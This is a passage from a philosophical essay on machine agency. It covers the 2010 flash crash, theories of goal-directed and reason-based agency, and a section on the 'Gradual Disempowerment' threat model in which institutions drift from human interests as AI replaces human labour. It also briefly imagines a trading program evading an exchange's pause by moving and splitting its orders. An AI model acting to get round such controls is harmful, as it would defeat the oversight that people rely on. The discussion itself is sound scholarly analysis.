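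This is a good objection to much writing about technology. People wrote the German war plan, and one of those responsible for it was talking to the Kaiser. Someone who claims that a technology forced a decision should at least be able to say who bought it and whether the buyer could have refused.

But identifying the people involved doesn't show that any one of them was in control. The Internet Governance Project's own essay distinguishes one person's control over a machine from control spread across many people, as in the price system. Humans control that system too, but the essay acknowledges that it is "not in the direct control of any one of us". Shoppers' decisions about whether to buy bread help determine its price, for example, but no single shopper sets it.

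Winner replies more modestly, admitting that his approach is one-sided but defending it as a way to raise questions that people overlook when they ask only who makes the decisions. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since people can make every choice without anyone choosing the result. If the objectors are right that there are always people behind the machine, that gives little reason to think the machine is an agent.

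### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their staffs' investigation that autumn as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. According to the SEC, the Dow Jones index of large American companies had fallen by 161 points, or about 1.5 per cent, by two o'clock. At 2:32 a large investor started to sell 75,000 "E-Mini" contracts, whose value follows an index of 500 American shares. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* values the sale at $4.1 billion. According to Mother Jones (2010), the investor was Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm, whose selling program was set to sell at 9 per cent of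 the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

The selling program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, so if volume rose from 20,000 contracts to 100,000, its target rose from 1,800 to 9,000. This rule was flawed because heavy trading does not always mean that many people want to buy. The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly. When those programs resold their contracts, often to one another, volume rose although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts. The selling program responded by selling faster.

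The fall then spread from the contracts to shares, because traders who profit from price gaps between the two markets bought the cheaper E-Minis and sold shares. Some high-frequency firms' programs stopped trading, the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported, which left even fewer buyers. The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that $1 trillion of market value had briefly disappeared. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds, after which their price steadied and began to rise. The Dow closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

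No one seems to have intended the 2010 flash crash. One investor wanted to sell its contracts and had every reason to want a good price for them, and the high-frequency firms wanted small, quick profits. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in a statement, *Crash Cart* (2010), that there was "no one culprit". In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the fall, but they accused him of manipulating prices for profit, not of planning a crash.

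In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. In a later version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues found that when prices fell, the most active of these traders kept trading as they had on the previous three days. In the falling market this made things worse, without any program acting against its owner.

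During the worst few minutes, probably nobody could have worked out what was happening in time to intervene. But people could still influence the outcome, and the five-second pause helped because people at the exchange had decided in advance when trading should stop. Melman's side can fairly add that the investor chose a rule that ignored the price. Even so, people lost control to a set of interacting programs, and nothing about the crash suggests that the programs, or the market as a whole, were trying to cause it.

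### Losing influence without an opponent

The market recovered the same afternoon. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much slower loss of influence that people might never reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do. One reason they give is that people deliberately steer these institutions, for instance by voting or going on strike. A reason they think may matter more is that the institutions can't run without people. About 60 per cent of US national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output, so firms need people as staff and as customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

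Suppose AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. Firms that kept their human staff would lose business to firms that didn't, and governments would face similar pressure from rival governments. One of their main reasons for serving people would weaken as they needed people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources, depend less on taxing their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to them.

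Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax the profits from AI and share out the money would only move the problem, because citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed revenue from them.

In relative disempowerment, people might become richer than they are today while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they might struggle to afford land, energy or food even while the economy is booming by the usual measures.

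None of this requires an AI to seize power or even to malfunction. Kulveit and colleagues say that institutions could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and stresses that no single agent causes it.

How likely these scenarios are depends heavily on how far AI can replace people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The comparison with oil states is not decisive either. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live under governments that still need most other people,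 and that nobody has yet seen a government that needed almost no one.

For the question of agency, the prediction's assumptions matter more than its accuracy. The argument Kulveit and colleagues make requires AI systems that do people's jobs well and cheaply, but it would be no weaker if someone proved that those systems were not agents in the philosophers' sense.

### Whether agency changes hands

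Step 5 treats agency as something like a fixed quantity, so that whatever technology gains, humans lose. Ellul sometimes wrote this way too: "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." Winner describes this as "a one-for-one exchange".

Some losses do require a matching gain. If one shareholder's votes rise from 40 to 60 per cent of the total, everyone else's combined votes must fall from 60 to 40. Relative disempowerment is also about shares, so if people have a smaller share of economic influence, something else has a larger one. But the capacity to act is not a share of anything, so people can lose it without anyone else gaining it, as when drivers in a traffic jam lose most of their control over when they get home.

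Even if control passes from people to something else, that thing need not be an agent. Winner quotes the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who thought that a scientific analysis of behaviour takes control away from "autonomous man" and turns it over to the environment. Skinner was describing a complete transfer of control, but he didn't think the environment was a person.

Delegation also poses a problem for step 5 because it can extend what a person can do. Suppose a novelist who can't read Korean hires a translator. She has less say over each sentence of the Korean edition than she had over the original, but she now has readers in Seoul. The translator hasn't taken those readers from her. If she uses a translation program instead, her reach may grow by just as much, whether or not the program is an agent.

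A defender of step 5 might say that a person who can't judge the translation she delegated has still lost something. That is true, and the loss could be serious if nobody else could check the translation either, or if she couldn't withdraw a bad edition. The investor in 2010 similarly gave up its say over the price when its program sold $4.1 billion worth of contracts in 20 minutes without any human taking part. So delegating can let a person do more while giving her less control over how someone or something else does the job, whether she relies on a careless translator, a faulty program or the post office.

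### What resistance would look like

Heystee calls Ellul's technique "out-of-control" but declines to call it "rogue". A rogue AI would work against us and frustrate our aims, whereas technique, as Ellul describes it, doesn't struggle against anyone, and people take part in it willingly and often enjoy the results.

An uncontrolled process starts to look like an agent when it opposes correction in varied ways for the sake of one outcome. Opposition alone is not enough, since a boulder is hard to push. Even varied opposition can mislead us. If people block a flood with sandbags, the water may run around the end of the wall, then come up through a drain, and finally pour over the top. Each time, the water is only moving downhill from wherever it is, though it looks inventive. It will never climb a bank to reach lower ground on the other side.

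Influenza is a harder case, because new strains spread among people whose vaccines protected them against the old ones. But no single virus particle responds to the vaccine. The strains the vaccine stops die out, and others that happen to differ replace them. Whether a lineage of viruses could pursue a goal depends on what goal-directedness requires.

A goat in a pen is much easier to classify. It pushes at the gate, then tries a gap in the fence, then climbs on the water trough and jumps. If the farmer blocks one way out, it looks for another, and if he opens the gate to the field, it stops looking. This behavior can be good evidence that the goat has a goal, even if it never escapes and remains entirely under the farmer's control.

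The selling program of 2010 did nothing like this. It could not sell while the exchange paused trading, and when trading resumed it went on selling by the same rule. Suppose instead that it had moved its orders to a different exchange during the pause, split them among accounts in other names when that exchange shut it out, and stopped only once it had sold all 75,000 contracts. The investigators would then have had some reason to ask what it was trying to do. They would have had that reason even if the exchanges had blocked every order.

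## Agency as the pursuit of goals

The goat in the pen looks like an agent because it seems to be after something. On some accounts of agency, little more is required. An agent is a system that pursues goals, even if it isn't conscious and can't reflect on its reasons. These accounts are the natural starting point for defending premise 3 of the popular argument, that whatever directs its own behaviour is an agent, because machines can meet a low standard more easily.

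The accounts disagree about what pursuing a goal involves. Applying each one to a thermostat, a chess program and an image classifier makes them easier to compare. A chess program picks a move by calculating what could follow from it. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "panda".

### The intentional stance

*True Believers*, by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the thing's make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what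 it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and that there is no further fact to look for inside it. He writes more about belief than about agency, but a system that acts on its beliefs and desires is an agent by almost any definition.

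The chess program passes easily. A player often faces thirty or more legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Someone who assumes that the program wants to win can rule out most of the others, which she could hardly do by studying its circuits. The thermostat only just passes. We can say that it will switch off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough, but Dennett admits that this credits it with too much, because it has no concept of heat and the same device could control the water level in a tank. He imagines giving it an eye that can spot people shivering, some facts about geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating a room, and more reasonable to say that its internal states are about heat.

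The image classifier is a doubtful case. From the design stance, we can already predict that it will label a photograph "panda", since its makers built it to label pandas. We could make the same prediction by assuming that it wants to be right and believes that it is looking at a panda, but we don't need to.

Dennett has to show that not everything passes this test. His example is the lectern in his lecture room. If the lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it should stay put, which is what it does. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and made up its beliefs to fit.

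### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

One objection to excluding the lectern because of what we already knew is that whether something has beliefs can't depend on who is observing it. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat has no need to attribute beliefs to it, while someone who knows nothing about thermostats may find it useful to do so.

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. If having beliefs just means being usefully predictable from the intentional stance, it seems that we have beliefs only for observers as limited as ourselves.

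Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose that a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But the market would have carried on in the same way if he had moved his fingers differently or used other words, or if a colleague had placed the order. In all these cases somebody ordered 500 shares, a pattern the Martians can't see by following particles. Dennett thinks we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would work is an objective fact.

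In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say more exactly what makes a pattern real. He prints ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make five black bars, and then adds random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, sending the rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it takes far fewer. As the errors increase, the list gets longer, until using the rule saves nothing. Dennett says that a pattern exists in the data if some description of it is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". On this account, the bars could be a real pattern even if a creature's eyes couldn't pick them out.

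He calls the resulting position "mild realism" and compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody finds a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but it helps us predict when the object will topple. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds it unclear how realist this position is. It proposes a stricter test, under which a system properly contains a pattern only if a short program could translate the system's states into the pattern. This would make it harder to read a pattern into something by using a complicated enough interpretation.

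The reply works against Nozick's Martians, since the pattern in the broker's behaviour doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. It is less helpful with simple machines. A thermostat's behaviour has a pattern, but "on below 20 degrees, off above" describes it at least as briefly as any description in terms of beliefs and desires. A real pattern in a machine's behaviour is therefore not enough. Beliefs and desires have to be part of the best description of that behaviour, and for the thermostat they probably aren't.

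### Floridi and Sanders's three criteria

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define agency without referring to beliefs or desires. They count a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system responds to a stimulus by changing its state. An autonomous system can also change its state without a stimulus. An adaptable system can change the rules by which its state changes.

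Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to consider. For example, an estate agent and an electrician may inspect the same house and record different things, and neither would be wrong.

As most of us think of it, a thermostat changes state only when the temperature does, so it is not autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, even if it has run all winter without anyone touching it. A trained image classifier does nothing until someone gives it a photograph, and it applies the same rule to every photograph, so it is neither autonomous nor adaptable.

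The level of abstraction matters more for the chess program. Suppose it keeps calculating while its opponent thinks, and after each game it adjusts how it values different positions. Someone who follows its games for a season without seeing the code will find that it meets all three criteria. Its programmer sees in the code a single fixed procedure for adjusting the values. At her level of abstraction the rules never change, so the program isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

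The programmer's greater knowledge doesn't make her answer the right one. If the most detailed level were always the right one, people would probably not count as agents either, since our brains presumably follow physical laws that never change. It is more sensible to choose the level that suits the purpose of the inquiry. Two people with different purposes can then give opposite answers about the same program and both be right, so whether it is an agent has no answer independent of purpose.

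### Dretske's learning condition

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, thought that a system's history matters. He held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that only learning can put thought in charge. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his conditions for a piece of behaviour to be an action:

1. The system has an internal state that goes along with some feature of its environment.
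2. The system learns to produce the behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes along with that feature.

Butlin illustrates them with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at a few pellets, likes the taste, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. It wouldn't have learned this if the state had nothing to do with red pellets.

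A thermostat isn't an agent under Dretske's conditions. It has a suitable internal state, such as a metal strip that bends as the room cools, but the manufacturer connected the strip to the heating and the thermostat learned nothing. Whether a chess program is an agent depends on how it came to play as it does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions largely by standards that its engineers and their chess advisers had worked out. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to judge positions by playing against itself millions of times, so only AlphaZero has much claim to meet the conditions.

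Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should be necessary, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. Butlin admits that the learning condition needs more defence than he gives it, but points out that without it some plants would count as agents, including the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He also suggests that agents may need to be autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense, with some independence from what their designers knew.

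Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, gives a fuller defence. He argues that behaviour is an agent's own only if the mechanism that produces it belongs to the agent, and that agents come to own such mechanisms by learning. He calls this "control", meaning a system's control of its own behaviour rather than people's ability to stop it. His example is a simple program that plays a blocking game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step left or right, and the program has to move the same way. The program is not given the arrows' meanings and has to learn them. As it does, its responses depend less on its designers and more on its own past.

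Räz accepts that nobody is an agent at birth. That may be tolerable for newborn babies, but many spiders can spin a working web without any practice, and it is hard to believe that spinning a web is just something that happens to a spider. A defender of Räz's view could count the evolution of this ability as the spider's learning. But then it isn't clear why an engineer's design work couldn't count as a thermostat's learning.

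### Butlin's amendment

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet assigns each category a probability for a given photograph. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network so that it will do slightly better next time. Eventually some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with photographs of pandas and produces the answer "panda", and training has preserved this connection because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It has a function, but that isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

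Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. Researchers trained DQN by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward after each thing it does. The reward doesn't specify what DQN should have done. What DQN does also affects what it sees next, whereas AlexNet's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. So a move that earns DQN no points now may be the only way to reach a place where it can earn many.

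Butlin concludes that an agent must learn to produce outputs for what they later make possible. In his "instrumental view", a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode.

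A small example shows how a program can do this. DQN relies on a method called Q-learning, which keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. The number estimates how much reward will follow in total. After each action, the program updates its estimate:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*R* + *γ* × *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

*R* is the reward just received, and *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is the current estimate for the best action in the next situation. The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate *α* sets how far each new experience moves the estimate.

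Suppose that the learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. Action A pays nothing but leads to a situation in which the only available action pays 10 and ends the episode. Action B pays 1 and ends the episode at once. The estimates develop as follows:

| Times tried | A | The action after A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
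| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 0.875 |
| Very many | nearly 9 | nearly 10 | nearly 1 |

On the first pass along A, the program receives no reward and its estimate for the next situation is still 0, so its estimate for A stays at 0. The later action then gives a reward of 10, and the estimate for that action moves halfway there, to 5. On the second pass, A leads to a situation now valued at 5, so the estimate for A rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The estimate for B can never rise above 1, so the program already rates A higher than it could ever rate B, although A itself has never produced a reward.

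After one try of each, B looks better, so the program has to try A again despite its lower estimate. Designers usually arrange this by making the program act at random some of the time. The discount also has to be above 0, because otherwise the estimate for A would stay at 0 and the program would settle on B.

AlexNet's training has no counterpart to Q-learning's term for the next situation. An engineer could still train a network like AlexNet to choose A by labelling A as the correct answer, and could even train it to copy a Q-learner perfectly. Butlin denies that the copy would be an agent, because its own training never took account of the later reward that explains why the labels favour A.

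On this view the thermostat and AlexNet are not agents, while AlphaZero probably is. Butlin also thinks that a program remains an agent after engineers stop it from learning, since its outputs still result from what it learned earlier. But he excludes programs that plan with a programmer-supplied model of their environment, because they haven't learned. That seems to exclude Deep Blue, which is odd, because it chose its moves for what they would later make possible, and did so more explicitly than DQN.

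Butlin considers basing agency on reasoning in the moment instead of on learning. He objects that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much of this reasoning, so such an account wouldn't distinguish them. This is a good reason not to require such reasoning for agency, but we could still count it as a second way of being an agent, alongside the kind of learning that DQN did.

### Would it have acted differently?

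*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for distinguishing agents from things that merely happen to produce a useful result. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit passes, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does not, since it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

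They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the left nine times out of ten, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to heading left, it has adapted to a change in what its actions achieve.

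The experimenter can change the ice as well, so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. By changing one thing at a time, she can also find out what the mouse wants. If she makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese should stop responding to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat would still turn the device on when the room is cold, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement, so the thermostat and the process that created it pass the test together. Similarly, they consider the training process in reinforcement learning an agent, but generally not the program it produces, once that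 program has stopped learning. Butlin would call the finished program an agent. Both accounts consider the program's history, but Butlin attributes agency to the program because of that history, whereas Kenton and colleagues attribute it to a larger system that includes the training.

A finished image classifier also fails the test, since it would keep outputting "panda" whatever the consequences. The classifier together with its training seems to pass, because training would have produced a network that gave different answers if someone had swapped the labels for pandas and cats. Kenton and colleagues accept something similar in their analysis of a learning system with an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. They count the critic as an agent, although its only aim is to predict accurately. If the critic counts, it is hard to see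 why AlexNet in training shouldn't, and the test then doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of learning as Butlin does.

The chess program shows a difficulty with the test. Suppose the rules change so that bishops move like knights. A program that reads the rules from a file will choose different moves as soon as someone updates the file, but a program with the rules in its code has to be rewritten. We can inform a person of the change by telling her, but with a program it may be unclear whether we have informed it or built a new one.

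### Frames of reference

The result of the causal test also depends on which variables the investigator includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If she leaves out the system's actual goal, the test will identify one of that goal's causes as the goal instead. A detailed model of the actor and critic contains two agents, while a coarser model of the same system contains one.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this holds for agency in general. They adapt four conditions from a definition that Xabier Barandiaran and two co-authors developed with living things in mind. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues claim that we can't apply any of these conditions without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine. They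 call the set of four choices a reference frame.

For the boundary, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, we might count the stick as part of the person or as part of her surroundings. For the source of action, they rely on the fact that the result of the causal test depends on the choice of variables.

Any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises mathematically in research that tries to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. If a system receives no reward whatever it does, all its possible actions are equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with that "goal". Researchers have to add a principle, such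 as preferring simpler goals, to get a useful answer.

Some programs respond differently to different inputs but always give the same response to the same input. We can call such a program adaptive because its responses vary with the input, or not adaptive because the rule that produces them never changes.

The argument about boundaries is the least convincing of the four. The person and the person with the stick are two different things, so it is no surprise if we get different answers when we ask about each. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. The argument about goals is better, but experiments can rule out many silly goals. For example, we can tell a working thermostat from a broken one by opening a window in January and seeing whether it responds.

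Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame "arbitrary", which goes further than their argument supports. A car's speed is also relative to a frame, but a police officer who measures it relative to the road hasn't made an arbitrary choice. Some systems may also get the same verdict in every frame that anyone has reason to use. A woman picking apples would presumably count as an agent in all of these frames, and a brick wouldn't count as one in any of them. So the argument casts much more doubt on verdicts about borderline cases than on verdicts about clear ones, though many machines are borderline.

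If agency does depend on a frame, we need a way to choose one. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's stance could supply a principle for choosing the frame that best predicts or explains the system. Similarly, *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) treats the study of agency as a search for effective models rather than for properties that agents have in themselves. This may suit a scientist who wants to predict a system, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the system itself has the capacity to act, rather than how best to model it.

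### Agents that model their own options

Davoody Beni (2026) takes the opposite approach in *Agency as a functional kind*, published in *Mind & Language*, and looks for the one property that makes something an agent. A functional kind is a group of things that belong together because of what they do, whatever they are made of. Clocks, for example, may contain a pendulum or a quartz crystal. Davoody Beni proposes that the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions, which means they can represent what would happen if they acted in different ways. The definition draws on computational neuroscience and deliberately leaves room for artificial agents.

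This resembles the causal test, but here the system, rather than the investigator, has to consider what would happen if things were different. If the mouse learned to go left purely by habit, it would pass the causal test without representing any outcomes.

A thermostat doesn't represent what the heating will do, and an image classifier doesn't represent what its answers will lead to, though it may represent a great deal about photographs. A chess program that searches ahead, such as Deep Blue, seems to qualify because it works out what could happen after each move it might make. Butlin's view seems to exclude Deep Blue. It is less clear whether the Q-learner qualifies. It has an estimate for B even when it chooses A, but the estimate is a single number and doesn't represent what B would lead to. R-Max, another learning program Butlin describes, would qualify more easily because it records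 which situation each action is likely to produce and looks several steps ahead.

However, modelling outcomes may not be enough for pursuing a goal. A program that worked out the consequences of every legal chess move and then picked one at random wouldn't be trying to win. A program could also choose each action carefully but later undo its own work. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, argues that systems become more like agents as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose, and that accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this.

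### Whether goal-directed agents must be autonomous

None of these accounts requires an agent to run unattended. A chess program is just as predictable from the intentional stance when its programmer sits beside it, ready to unplug it. The mouse can pass the causal test while an experimenter watches it. Floridi and Sanders list autonomy as a condition, but they mean the ability to change state without a stimulus, which a system can have under constant supervision. The condition that an agent be the source of its own actions also allows supervision, since a bird that flaps its wings in front of a zookeeper is still the source of the flapping.

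Dretske, Räz and Butlin require an agent to have learned, so they make one kind of autonomy, Russell and Norvig's, necessary for agency. On Dretske's account it is also close to sufficient, since a spam filter that learns would probably meet his conditions. Butlin's example of AlexNet is a good reason to think that it isn't sufficient, at least for anyone who doubts that a spam filter is an agent.

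Running unattended isn't enough to make something an agent on any of these accounts. If it were, the rock in the pipe would be an agent, since it may go for decades without human help.

Premise 3 can still be true if a system "directs its own behaviour" when it has learned to choose outputs for what they later make possible. On Butlin's view, any such system is an agent, and DQN was one in 2015. But premise 2 then fails, because the absence of human intervention doesn't show that a system has learned to do this. A better argument that machines can be agents would leave out autonomy and point to how they pursue goals. It would support only minimal agency, but it would apply equally well to a program that a person was monitoring.

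## Agency as acting for reasons

When most people say that somebody did something, they mean more than minimal agency. If we ask why a woman is crossing the road, we expect to hear something like "she wants a coffee and thinks the café opposite is open". Many philosophers hold that behaviour is action in the full sense only if it comes from reasons like these. The claim that machines have become agents in the way people are requires that they act for such reasons, not just that they pursue goals.

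### Davidson's belief and desire

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard account of acting for reasons in a 1963 article, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". For Davidson, a reason combines a desire (or some other favourable attitude) with a belief that a particular action will satisfy it. In his example, a man flips a switch because he wants to light the room and believes the switch will do it. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson says the man has done one thing, which we can describe in several ways. He turned on the light intentionally, but he didn't alert the prowler intentionally.

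Davidson later used this point to define agency. A person is the agent of an act if what she does is intentional under at least one description. If she tips out a cup of coffee thinking it is tea, tipping out the coffee is her action, because she meant to empty the cup. If someone jogs her elbow and the coffee spills, the spill isn't her action, because no description makes it intentional.

The belief and desire must also cause the action. A man who is fond of his rich aunt and hopes to inherit from her has two reasons to visit her, but he may go purely out of fondness. Davidson argued that the best explanation of the difference between having a reason and acting on it is that the reason someone acts on causes the action.

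Davidson's own example of a climber shows that a belief and a desire can cause behaviour without making it intentional. The climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands open. His belief and desire cause exactly the movement they give him a reason to make, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that the belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way", and he doubted that anyone could say precisely what that way was.

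A machine could have the same problem. A control program might calculate that it should close a valve, and the calculation might overheat the processor, tripping a safety switch that closes the valve. The program's goal would have caused the valve to close, but only by accident. One common proposal is that the behaviour must be sensitive to the content of the reason. This case fails that requirement because the overheating would have closed the valve completely even if the program had calculated that it should close it only halfway.

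Whether a machine could have the belief and desire depends on what beliefs and desires are. Davidson argued in the 1970s that only a creature that can interpret another's speech has beliefs, which excludes dogs. Other accounts are less demanding. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes one from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The paper surveys several theories and concludes that, on almost all of them, AI agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires.

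### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. Someone who answers "No particular reason" still accepts that the question applies. But it doesn't apply if the person didn't know she was doing the thing, or knew it only by observing herself. For example, if a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's, we can ask him why he is sawing, but not why he is sawing Smith's plank.

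Anscombe thought that people usually know what they are doing without having to watch themselves do it. She compared a man who shops from a list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter but the man buys margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective then records the purchase as butter, that mistake is in the notes.

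A log of the commands a machine has run would resemble the detective's notes. Something like the shopper's list would be a representation of the machine's action that leads the machine to perform it, and that the machine uses to correct its behaviour when the two don't match. An AI agent's written plan might play this role, though only tests can show whether the plan guides what the agent does. An agent doesn't need to be able to say why it is acting. Anscombe, for example, asked why a cat is crouching and slinking along, and answered that it is stalking a bird.

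### Frankfurt on guidance and on desires about desires

Davidson distinguished actions from mere happenings by what came before them. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, argued instead that a bodily movement is an action if the agent is guiding it as it happens. By this test, too, the climber's loss of grip isn't an action, because he isn't guiding his hands as they open.

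Frankfurt pointed out that guiding something doesn't require interfering with it. A driver who is satisfied with his car's speed and direction as it coasts downhill may never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to adjust it. Agents also don't guide all of their self-correcting movements. Our pupils widen and narrow to suit the light, but a mechanism inside us controls them and we don't.

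On Frankfurt's account, a spider acts when it guides its own legs across the floor, but not when a boy ties strings to its legs and moves them in the same pattern. Frankfurt concluded that the contrast between action and mere movement also applies to creatures that have no idea of a reason. A machine could therefore act without anything as elaborate as the beliefs Davidson requires of an agent. But the machine as a whole would have to guide its movements, and it is hard to say what distinguishes a simple machine as a whole from a mechanism inside it.

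The coasting driver also weakens the popular argument from autonomy. A supervisor who watches an AI agent, likes what she sees and doesn't intervene may still be guiding what happens. So the absence of human intervention doesn't even show the absence of human guidance. But her guidance wouldn't rule out the agent's own, just as a rider can guide a ride while letting her horse pick its way down a hillside.

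Frankfurt's earlier article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), sets a much higher standard, but for being a person rather than for being an agent. People have desires about their own desires. An unwilling drug addict, for example, wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it a "wanton", and he included animals and small children. Wantons can act, and can even reason about how to get what they want, but Frankfurt didn't count them as persons. A machine that has several goals and always acts on the strongest would be a wanton at best.

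### Korsgaard on treating reasons as reasons

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who draws on Kant, also requires that an agent be able to question its desires. A dog that wants to chase a rabbit will chase it unless something distracts or stops it. A woman who wants revenge can step back and ask whether her desire is a reason to do anything. Once she has asked, the strength of the desire alone can't settle what she does. She has to decide whether to treat it as a reason, and Korsgaard thinks this decision makes the resulting action her own.

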